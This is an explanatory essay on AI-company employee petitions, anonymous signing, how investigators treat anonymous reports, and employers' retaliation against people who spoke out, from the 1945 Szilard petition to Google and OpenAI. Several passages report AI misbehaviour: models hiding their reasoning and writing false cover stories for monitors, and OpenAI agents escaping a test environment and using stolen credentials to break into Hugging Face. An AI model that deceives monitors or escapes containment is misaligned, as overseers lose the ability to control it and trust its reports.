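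The label "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" also doesn't show whether the four signers reached their view separately or worked on the same safety team and persuaded each other to sign. Outsiders also can't follow what the four did afterward, as they can with Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who signed again in July 2026. The anonymous signers may have changed their minds or resigned over the issue.

The letter does not explain how anyone checked the identities of the six anonymous signers. The seven named signers were in effect vouching for them, since they would have looked foolish if any of the six had turned out to be an impostor. The letter's second demand, for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns, would let employees confirm that a reporting channel hides their identities. Readers of a petition need a different check, that an anonymous signer is really an employee.

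### The checks behind "We Will Not Be Divided"

"We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter on military uses of AI, required signers to use a work email address, a badge or a document to prove that they worked at Google or OpenAI. A single reviewer looked at the proof. If a signer wanted to stay anonymous, the organisers deleted their details within 24 hours, and the public list gave their company but not their name.

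Each step that protects an anonymous signer makes the signature harder for readers to trust. A work email address is good proof of employment, because an outsider would have to break into a company account to fake it, but the company runs that account and may be able to see the message. A photograph of a badge avoids the company's servers but is easier to forge. Neither shows whether the person works on military contracts or in an unrelated job.

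With one reviewer, only one person can leak the names, but nobody catches that person's mistakes. Engadget reported that the organisers did not work for Google or OpenAI. The companies therefore had no power over them as employers, but the organisers couldn't recognise a colleague or look someone up in the staff directory.

Deleting signers' details gives them the strongest protection, because neither a hacker nor a company lawyer with a court order can get a name that no longer exists. But it also means nobody can audit the list afterwards. In their log of errors, the organisers recorded one false signature that got through. They also acknowledged that once they had deleted the details, they could not trace a duplicate if someone had signed twice.

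Only one signature is known to be false on a list that TechRadar put at almost a thousand, but the real number is probably higher. Colleagues can spot a made-up name, and people can complain if someone else uses theirs, but nobody can object to a false "Anonymous". Duplicates are less worrying. If half the list was anonymous and one anonymous entry in ten was a duplicate, the total would fall by only about fifty.

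The organisers could have caught some duplicates by keeping a hash, or scrambled version, of each email address. The same address always produces the same hash, so a second signature would match the first, and nobody can reverse the hash to recover the address. But when the signers all work for a known employer, such as Google, the employer could hash its list of staff addresses and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent that, but the organisers would have to keep the key, which a thief or a court could try to obtain. Deleting the names properly seems to mean accepting some loss of accuracy.

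### How many signers hide

By Engadget's count, roughly half of the first 450 or so signers of the February letter stayed anonymous, close to the 2024 share of six in thirteen. Only about a quarter were anonymous on the launch list of "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter that the AI companies welcomed. More than 1,000 Amazon employees, all unnamed, warned their chief executive about the damage the company's AI could do to democracy, jobs and the environment (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

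Staff seem more likely to sign anonymously when a letter puts pressure on their own employer. Four letters are too few to establish this, and the organisers' procedures differed, but it fits what the 2024 signers wrote about retaliation. A high share of anonymous signatures therefore suggests that staff were worried about their employer's reaction, whether or not they had reason to be.

Anonymity also works better in a large company. When the February letter had just over 200 signers, more than 160 came from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Axios compared these figures with the companies' workforces, which were nearly 200,000 at Google's parent company and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff were therefore about five times as likely to have signed, and its anonymous signers had far fewer colleagues to hide among. A manager may be able to guess who signed by remembering who complained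 about the Pentagon at a staff meeting.

Most whistleblowers are eventually identified or leave, according to the Moody College of Communication's *Inside the hidden voice*. Craig Scott, a professor there, studied an employee of the Norwegian National Lottery who remained anonymous for 29 months, a case he chose because it was so unusual. Petitioners can stay anonymous more easily, because signing a general text along with hundreds of others reveals only an opinion. A whistleblower's report has to contain details, which often point to the few people who could have known them. Critics dislike the vagueness of petitions, but it is part of what makes anonymous signing safe.

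### What a missing name costs

Anonymity gets more people to sign. In the invented workforce of 100 used earlier, about 6 people would sign after a threat if the danger were real. A promise of anonymity that staff trusted would raise that to nearly 30, undoing most of the threat's effect.

This depends on an accurate count. If there were no danger, about 10 of the 100 employees would sign. Twenty false signatures would bring the total to 30, which is what an outsider would expect to see if the danger were real. The company could quickly disprove false signatures on a named list by comparing them with its payroll. If the list is anonymous, the outsider should trust the total about as much as he trusts the organisers' checks.

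Staff also have to believe the promise. If only 5 of the 100 sign an anonymous letter, an outsider can't tell whether most employees see no danger or don't trust a stranger with a photograph of their badge.

A named signer also risks his reputation if his warning proves wrong or his colleagues think it silly, so he has a reason to think before signing. An anonymous signer can be careless without that risk. Nobody can ask him what he saw, what would convince him he was mistaken, or whether he had just been passed over for promotion. The petition that Szilard offered to *Science* without its signers' names would have had the same weakness.

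Naming some signers partly makes up for the anonymity of the rest. If half of 450 signers give their names, reporters and legislators have over 200 people to call. The named signers can't speak for the anonymous half, but they signed the same text and can explain why they did.

### How investigators treat anonymous reports

Researchers have mostly studied anonymous reports of fraud, where an investigator has to decide whether to believe the report and how much to spend on it. For some years a natural starting point was *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011), which described an experiment with 83 experienced members of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. The members judged an accusation that executives had falsified financial reports, and the paper suggested that an anonymous accusation would be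 less effective than one from a known source.

The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. He had also generated the data for this one and provided nothing to support them when asked. His co-author, Jacob Rose, had requested the retraction. The study is therefore not evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right.

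In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) gave a case study to 47 heads of internal audit and 47 of their deputies, who had on average 13 years' experience of the work. Each read one allegation of false financial reporting from either a named or an anonymous source. In half of the cases the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in controls the auditors had already evaluated, and in the other half he had got around the controls.

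The audit chiefs found the anonymous reports less credible but did not set aside significantly less money to investigate them. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately ignored their doubts and intended to investigate fully. With only 94 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest difference in spending. People may also be more conscientious in a case study than with a real budget.

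They were also less inclined to believe allegations about weak controls, which reflected badly on their own work. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose 2012), the published version, found that the auditors nevertheless gave these allegations more money, an effect the 2008 summary had not found. In both versions, the auditors' beliefs were a poor predictor of their actions.

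In *External investigators' follow-up intentions when whistleblowers report healthcare fraud*, Kaplan, Lanier and colleagues (2020) asked highly experienced healthcare investigators to play the part of an insurance investigator who receives a report that a medical provider is billing fraudulently. The investigators found a named report more credible than an anonymous one and were more inclined to follow it up. The difference in credibility statistically accounted for the whole difference in their intention to follow up. Whether the caller had first confronted the wrongdoer made no significant difference.

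The two results may conflict less than they appear to. A head of internal audit is responsible for his own company and may be blamed for ignoring a report that turns out to be true, while an insurer's investigator deals with many providers and can move on to a better case. If this difference explains the results, anonymity does the most harm when the recipient is free to ignore the report. The studies also measured different things, money in one and intentions in the other.

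*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment useful to anyone designing a reporting system. It tested whether investigators distrust an anonymous person because he has no name or because they can't ask him questions. Young (2015) describes the method in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*. He recruited compliance officers and accountants and showed them messages between an investigator and an employee of a fictional glass company. The employee reported that the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices so that about $2 million of revenue would fall in the wrong year.

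Some participants saw a named employee and others an anonymous one. The conversation had five versions. The employee told either the whole story or half of it in his first message. When the investigator asked for more, he supplied the rest, said he had nothing to add, said he would say no more, or didn't reply. Participants scored his credibility from 0 to 100 and allocated up to $100,000 to an investigation, knowing that any money left over would go to a compliance programme that the company urgently needed.

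Young and colleagues found that the anonymous employee was less credible than the named one when communication went only one way. When the two sides could exchange messages, there was no statistically significant difference in credibility. Participants allocated similar amounts to both kinds of report. The study may have missed a small difference, and it was supported by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. But the result makes sense, because an investigator can judge an anonymous person by how sensibly he answers questions.

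Data from real reporting systems suggest that companies confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones, but still confirm many of them. NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines, collected 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations in 2025. According to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median organisation received 55% of its reports anonymously. It confirmed, at least in part, 50% of the named reports and 34% of the anonymous ones.

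The lower confirmation rate for anonymous reports does not mean that the people who file them are less honest. People report different things when they withhold their names. Only 7% of reports about an imminent threat were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83% of all such reports, whereas 43% of complaints about rude colleagues were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 48%. A story is also harder to confirm when investigators can't question the person who told it, and in the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters ever came back to the system after filing. NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, so if more of those were anonymous, the true gap is wider.

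These findings apply only partly to petitions. An auditor can check an anonymous report against the accounts, but a newspaper reader can't check a petition's claims against a frontier AI company's test results, so he must rely almost entirely on how credible the anonymous signatures seem. A signature is also one-way communication, and Young's participants trusted the anonymous employee less when communication was one-way. An organiser could address this by letting verified anonymous signers answer reporters' questions through a secure channel, but deleting their contact details after a day would make that harder to arrange.

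### Unnamed staff in the press

Staff who want to be questioned without being publicly identified can talk to a reporter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control, and some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

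Mills directly quotes only one of these sources, identified as a researcher, who said that if companies made models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A university researcher could have made this prediction about future models. The more alarming claims, about what present models had done in tests, appear only in Mills's summary.

A petition signer endorses a particular text, but the sources in the Axios article did not sign anything, so readers cannot tell how many of them would agree with the sentence about "many employees". Some may have described only one company or one test. Some of the people who discussed the debate over training worked outside both companies. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen or several thousand.

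| | Named signature | Verified anonymous signature | Unnamed source in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person work there? | Reader can check | Reader relies on the organisers | Reader relies on the reporter |
| What does the person know? | Job is often easy to find | Only the employer is public | Whatever the reporter reveals |
| How many people agree? | Reader can count them | Count may include duplicates | A rough number of sources |
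| What did they agree to? | The published text | The published text | Unclear, apart from direct quotations |
| Who can ask questions? | Anyone | Nobody, once the organisers delete the details | The reporter |
| Who could reveal the name? | It is already public | The reviewer, until deletion | The reporter |

A reporter has the advantage of being able to ask a source how he knows, compare his account with that of someone on another team, and drop him if the two don't fit. This kind of two-way exchange closed the gap in the Young experiment. Readers don't see the exchange, however, so they have to trust her to have done it well. A reporter looking for worried employees will also find them in any large company, and people who thought the models were fine had less reason to call her.

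Readers can check parts of the Axios story in other ways. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is public evidence that the companies have much stronger models than the ones they sell. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, whose job is to keep its models' behaviour in line with human intentions, posted under his own name that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead. In these replies, neither company denied that staff are afraid, and a company has every reason to deny a false story of this kind.

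Readers can't check the test results. They don't know which models hid their reasoning, how often they did it, or whether the sources saw the evidence themselves or heard about it secondhand. They also can't check the sources' belief that executives would put profit ahead of safety, a judgement about character that would be hard to verify even if the sources were named.

Anonymity can also distract people from the message. In September 2018 *The New York Times* published an unsigned essay by a senior official who claimed to be resisting President Trump from inside his administration, and much of the argument that followed was about who had written it. Brian Richardson and Craig Scott studied the reactions, and a summary from the University of North Texas lists a conflict between attention to the message and attention to the writer's identity. A petition with hundreds of signers is less likely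 to set off this kind of guessing, because no single signer's identity would matter much.

The press can report disagreement more easily than a petition can. Some of Mills's sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. If the same people had written a petition, they would have needed wording that both groups could sign, and readers would probably not have learned that the second group existed.

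## What happened to people who signed or spoke out

Anonymous signers usually say they fear punishment. The experience of some insiders who identified themselves to their employers suggests how reasonable that fear is. The employer's motive is hard to establish because managers rarely write down that they punished someone for a warning. They cite another offence, which is sometimes real. Useful evidence includes when the employer began looking for an offence, whether it put its reasons in writing, and whether colleagues who did the same thing without criticising anyone kept their jobs.

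### The Army and the Chicago signers

On 4 July 1945, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in May 1943. Szilard had worked in Lindemann's Oxford laboratory before the war. Groves explained that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security" and said he was collecting all the facts "in order to prevent any unjustified action". If Szilard had given away secrets at that meeting, Groves could have had him charged under the Espionage Act.

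Lindemann's answer, dated 12 July, was no use to him. Lindemann was sorry to hear that Szilard had been indiscreet, and wrote that Szilard had always had "a bee in his bonnet" about the international implications of atomic energy. But he remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". When Lindemann had asked about a point from their own work at Oxford, Szilard had refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government.

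Groves did not mention the petition in his letter, and its first draft was only a day old. He had disliked Szilard for years, and in 1942 he had drafted a request to intern him as an enemy alien. Szilard had also gone around him that spring by visiting Byrnes. So the petition may not have started the inquiry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History places Groves's search for evidence after the bombings, when the petition had already failed, but the date on the letter shows that he was looking while Szilard was still collecting signatures. He was looking into a two-year-old conversation, which suggests that he wanted a reason to act against Szilard rather than responding to a particular breach.

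The evidence about the other signers comes from the "Important" and "Not Important" lists, which also gave the dates when many signers were terminated from the project. In his notes to Szilard's petition, Dannen treats the lists as a tool of retaliation.

The lists give fair grounds to suspect retaliation but do not prove it. A termination date does not show why someone left, and the Met Lab shrank after the war as scientists went back to universities. The second list probably dates from late 1946, just before the Army handed the project to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, when officials had an ordinary reason to review staff. But a general staff review would have listed everyone, and these lists covered the people who had signed one document. More than a year after Hiroshima, somebody wanted to know which of them mattered. To show retaliation, a historian would need to find that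 signers left sooner, or lost clearances more often, than colleagues in similar jobs who had not signed.

The museum goes further than Dannen. It says few signers were able to continue in the weapons industry, because many could not get a security clearance and others objected to the work. It gives no numbers and names nobody who lost a clearance.

Several well-known signers did well after the war:

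- Eugene Wigner became research director of the laboratory at Oak Ridge in 1946, later sat on the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, and received the commission's Fermi Award in 1958.
- Ralph Lapp advised the War Department's General Staff on atomic energy and then ran the nuclear physics branch of the Office of Naval Research.
- J. Ernest Wilkins Jr. spent much of his career designing nuclear reactors in industry.
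- John Simpson stayed at the University of Chicago and studied cosmic rays, while campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy.
- Larned Asprey, a junior chemist and soldier when he signed, joined Los Alamos in 1949 and worked there until he retired.

Wigner, Lapp and Asprey are clear counterexamples to a general blacklist, since the government trusted all three with secret work. Wilkins and Simpson are not, because neither needed to work on weapons to have a good career. All five cases are consistent with the museum's statement, which said "few" and not "none". These men are also the signers whose careers are easiest to trace, and the museum's point was that junior staff had little protection. A research assistant who failed to get a clearance in 1947 and took a job teaching chemistry would not appear in any encyclopedia. At most, the known careers show that signing did not disqualify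 a scientist whom the government wanted.

### Google: a letter, an organiser and a sit-in

Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed the Maven letter in 2018, and none of them seems to have said publicly that the company dismissed them for signing. Nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024, and no dismissals over it seem to have become public either. Firing thousands of engineers would have been extremely expensive, so organisers had more to fear, since a company can replace them one at a time.

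Two organisers of the November 2018 staff walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment said the next spring that the company had punished them. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, had also been a leading opponent of Maven. She said managers told her that her job would change dramatically and that she would have to give up her outside work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating. Because she had helped lead several protests, it is impossible to say which of them, if any, led to the change in her job.

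In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees, some of whom had campaigned against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. More than a thousand colleagues had signed a petition on the same subject and kept their jobs. Google said the four had repeatedly broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing material from other people's work. The four said the documents were open to all staff and that the company had fired them for organising. In December Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser message telling colleagues they had a legal right to organise. Google said she had misused a security tool.

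A year later, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, accused Google of illegally firing Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland, and of spying on employees. The complaint was an accusation for a judge to hear, not a finding, but it is better support for a claim of retaliation than either party's word because the officials behind it had taken evidence from both sides.

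In April 2024, Google fired employees after open protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) describes protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Protesters in New York and California sat in for nearly ten hours, and police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google fired 28 employees the next evening and about 20 more the following week. It said that physically impeding colleagues' work was "completely unacceptable behavior" and that protesters had refused repeated requests to leave.

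One worker told Alba and Love that the protesters had not obstructed anyone and had left as soon as anyone asked. That is hard to reconcile with the nine arrests, though it may be true of people who were not sitting in. Employees said some of the 28 people fired had been outside the offices. It is unclear how Google identified them, since security staff had scanned only some badges. The company also completed its "individual investigations" in about a day. The sit-in explains why Google fired the people who occupied an executive's office, but it is a much weaker explanation for firing those who stood outside in support, whose offence seems closer to holding an opinion.

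### What labour law protects

The law may also treat the nine arrested protesters differently from the people outside. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. An employer that fires someone for this may have to rehire them and make up their lost pay. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that workers who seized a factory in a sit-down strike had lost the law's protection, and a company would probably use the same argument against people who occupied an office.

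A letter doesn't have that problem, but its subject may fall outside the right, which covers action related to working conditions. A complaint about overtime clearly qualifies, but one about who buys the product may not. John Logan, a labour scholar at San Francisco State University, told Alba and Love that tech workers will probably argue that having a say in how the things they build are used is a working condition. An engineer whose code may help choose bombing targets could make a fairly strong case for that. An employer could reply that almost any business decision troubles someone on the staff, so a right to act on all of them would have no limit.

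A petition is therefore most likely to be protected under this law if it links its warning to the staff's own terms of employment. The right-to-warn signers asked for an end to agreements that threatened their equity, which is a matter of pay and contract terms. "We Will Not Be Divided" was about the Pentagon's use of AI and would be harder to defend. The act also excludes supervisors, so it would not protect many of the senior people who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Because it protects collective action, it may not cover an engineer who writes a memo to the board on her own behalf.

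### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo about weaknesses in the company's security and later shared it with board members. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the human resources department then gave him a formal warning.

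OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in *The Information*, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said this was common practice at OpenAI and that he had taken precautions. He also said that a lawyer questioned him before the dismissal about his views on AI progress and security, and that the company made it very explicit that his security memo was a major reason for firing him. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by NDTV, denied that he was fired for the concerns he had raised internally and with the board.

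If Aschenbrenner's version is right, this is the clearest case of retaliation at an AI company, because he took his concerns to the board, as a company should want staff to do. A board can't supervise security if staff are fired for telling it about security problems. But nearly all the detail comes from him, after his dismissal. Both accounts could also be partly true. He acknowledges sharing a document outside the company, and the memo may be why he was fired for it rather than reprimanded. OpenAI could then honestly say that it fired him for sharing the document.

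Company politics may also have been a motive. Woo and Palazzolo describe him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. If that alliance counted against him, his warning about security may have mattered mostly because of the people it embarrassed.

He did better after his dismissal than most people who lose a job over a memo can expect to. His long essay on superintelligence made him famous within weeks, and he went on to start an investment fund. According to Fortune (2025), critics say he offers more hype than insight, while his investors credit him with unusual foresight.

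### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's side of that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

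The trouble seems to have begun with a leak to *The Information*, which on 1 September published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, the company set out to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Investigators found that some of the chats with him used disappearing messages.

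Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. Someone leaking secrets would turn them on, but so would many people who care about privacy, including plenty of AI safety researchers. Once the messages are gone, OpenAI can't show what they contained, and the researchers can't show that they were harmless.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In the letter and in social media posts, they give their version of why they lost their jobs.

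| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, and he followed the rules as they stood while the company was still writing them |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
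| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported a mistaken click within minutes |

All three denied being the source of the Astra article. They pointed out that it had damaged their effort to get companies to agree on limits to models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Korbak said the company gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when.

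In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI thus seems to concede that this work was part of the problem, which fits what Korbak says he heard.

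Both accounts are incomplete and have weak points. The researchers present the dismissals as punishment for raising concerns or working with outside groups, but the reason Wang reports has nothing to do with either. She may think it was a pretext, or she may have been caught up in a leak inquiry that turned up something unrelated. OpenAI is unlikely to have dismissed her for her best-known contribution to the public debate, coining the word "pacing" that the July letter used, since the company says it helped to shape that letter. In their carefully worded denials, the researchers say they acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time", which leaves open that they broke a rule as OpenAI now reads it.

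The word "clear" weakens OpenAI's account, because if the policies were clear, the company could say which ones the three broke without revealing any secret. It may have good reasons for saying little, such as staff privacy or a possible lawsuit. It also had cause to worry about spying, because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But it was asking the public to trust its investigation, and it had told Korbak no more in private than it told everyone else.

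The whistleblower statutes would probably not have helped the three, because those laws protect reports to officials and managers, not conversations with an outside evaluator. They are better understood as people who lost their jobs in a dispute over how openly safety staff may work with outsiders than as signers whom OpenAI punished for a petition. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the rules on information to win that dispute.

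In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called that "absolutely false".

### How often employers retaliate

The best-known figure on how often employers punish people who speak out comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the auditors or the stock market regulator did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

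The data don't support the common use of this figure as the chance that a whistleblower will suffer. The figure is based on the allegations of a few dozen people at most. The study covers only frauds large enough to end up in court, so it leaves out every employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem, which would make the figure too high. It also leaves out frauds that stayed hidden because a company frightened the one employee who knew, which would make it too low. Finally, the study has no comparison group, which matters because companies caught in huge frauds often lay off staff who never spoke up.

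Surveys of ordinary employees give lower and less stable numbers. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal workers, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit that surveys workers, found that 21% of Americans who had reported misconduct in 2013 said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 79% in 2020. Much of such a large rise in seven years probably reflects changes in how the survey asked the question. The results also depend heavily on what people count as retaliation, which can range from dismissal to being snubbed by coworkers.

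None of these figures describes petition signers, who share the risk with many others and usually reveal only an opinion. This difference is consistent with what happened at Google, where thousands signed in 2018 without any known dismissal and a handful of organisers lost their jobs the next year. Signers can reasonably fear smaller harms, such as a missed promotion or a manager's lasting suspicion, but nobody has good data on those. The whistleblower studies are a better guide to the risks for organisers and for anyone who takes documents or detailed knowledge outside the company.

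### What punishment does to the warning

Punishment can frighten other people into silence. Wang told OpenAI's staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Korbak and colleagues argued that the vagueness made this worse, because if conduct that was normal last month can now end a career, employees have to guess what is allowed and will avoid anything that might not be. The argument is plausible, because a clear rule deters only the people who would break it. But the evidence that staff have gone quiet is thin and comes from the people who were fired. In late November, unnamed sources were still telling Axios about fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

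Deterrence also depends on other staff knowing about the punishment. The Army kept its lists of "Important" and "Not Important" signers secret, so the lists can't have scared anyone in 1946 who didn't know about them. Groves's letter to Lindemann stayed in the files too. If the Army did retaliate, it could have hurt particular people without discouraging the next petition.

An employer that makes an example of someone risks drawing public attention. The dismissals at OpenAI brought the researchers' warning about monitoring to people who would never have read a memo about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer eleven sets of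 questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also raised an earlier warning from two OpenAI employees, who had told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast. Congress might have paid far less attention to that exchange without the firings.

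Aschenbrenner's dismissal similarly helped him, because it gave an unknown researcher a story that interviewers wanted to hear. One of the workers Google fired in 2024 said that support for the Nimbus protests had grown since the sit-in, though campaigners have an incentive to say this. Such attention can be brief, and it goes mostly to people with dramatic stories. The 1945 signers did not benefit from it because their petition was secret.

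Much of the attention also goes to the insiders' conduct when it should go to their warnings. The first reports in October were not about whether OpenAI could still monitor its models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) led with the accusation, and later coverage was largely about phones, Signal and an executive's inbox. The three researchers had to spend most of a page of their four-page letter defending their behaviour before reaching their recommendations.

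The charge in these disputes is very often that someone mishandled information. Groves looked for a breach of secrecy, Google cited data security in 2019, and OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner and then the three researchers of mishandling sensitive material. One explanation is that this charge is the easiest to find. Insiders have their standing because they know confidential things, so almost any conversation they have with an outsider could break some confidentiality rule. An employer that wants to get rid of a critic only has to start enforcing rules it normally ignores.

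The other explanation is that people who are worried about a danger really do share more than they should. Someone who thinks a product could kill people will risk breaking a confidentiality rule when a contented colleague would not. Both explanations predict the same accusation against the same kind of person, so an outsider can't tell from the accusation which is right. OpenAI's disciplinary records could settle the question, because they would show whether the company had dismissed other staff who used disappearing messages or discussed documents with outside researchers but had never complained about safety. Those records aren't public, though a lawsuit might force the company to disclose some of them.

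Even a proven breach would not make the warning wrong. Wigner could have been careless with a classified paper and still been right about atomic bombs and cities. OpenAI has more or less accepted this in its own case. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the three people it had just dismissed, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

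## When staff pressure changes an employer's course

In 2018, Google gave up the Project Maven contract after staff objected, though its managers never conceded that the objectors were right.

### How Google's staff found out

Google won its part of Maven in September 2017 and told neither the public nor most of its employees. The work came through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases without Google's consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails from that month in which Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, thought the news would get out anyway and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms.

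An organiser who used the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that at least a dozen teams had heard about Maven by January 2018. Objectors from several parts of the company took their concerns to Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed the concerns. The objectors then gave up on official channels and described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the story in Gizmodo in March, about a week after word spread inside the company. Google told Gizmodo it was supplying open-source software that flagged images for people to review, "for non-offensive uses only".

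### The letter and the campaign around it

The objectors helped to write the letter to Sundar Pichai, which demanded that Google cancel Maven at once and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology. Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. In the text reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, the signers replied that the military could easily use it for these tasks after delivery. They also did not accept Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as an excuse. The closest they came to a threat was a warning that the contract would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

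About a hundred people signed on the first evening and a thousand within a day. At a company meeting that day, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice staff had apart from the question session. As Kim remembers it, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being able to ask was her voice. Another five or six hundred people signed by the end of the day. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April, and the total later reached about 4,000.

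Small groups then ran different parts of the campaign. One kept track of resignations, another made sure that staff raised Maven at every company meeting, and a third made memes, which managers began to count as a measure of discontent. Organisers could reach thousands of signers at once through an announcement list. Management held three two-hour meetings, for staff in the Americas, Europe and Asia, and invited even unpopular opinions. Kim says nobody defended the company, though employees who supported the contract may have preferred not to say so in front of hostile colleagues. Kim is a partisan source. Tarnoff's introduction to the interview cites nearly five thousand signers and dozens of resignations, which are higher numbers than those in news reports of the time.

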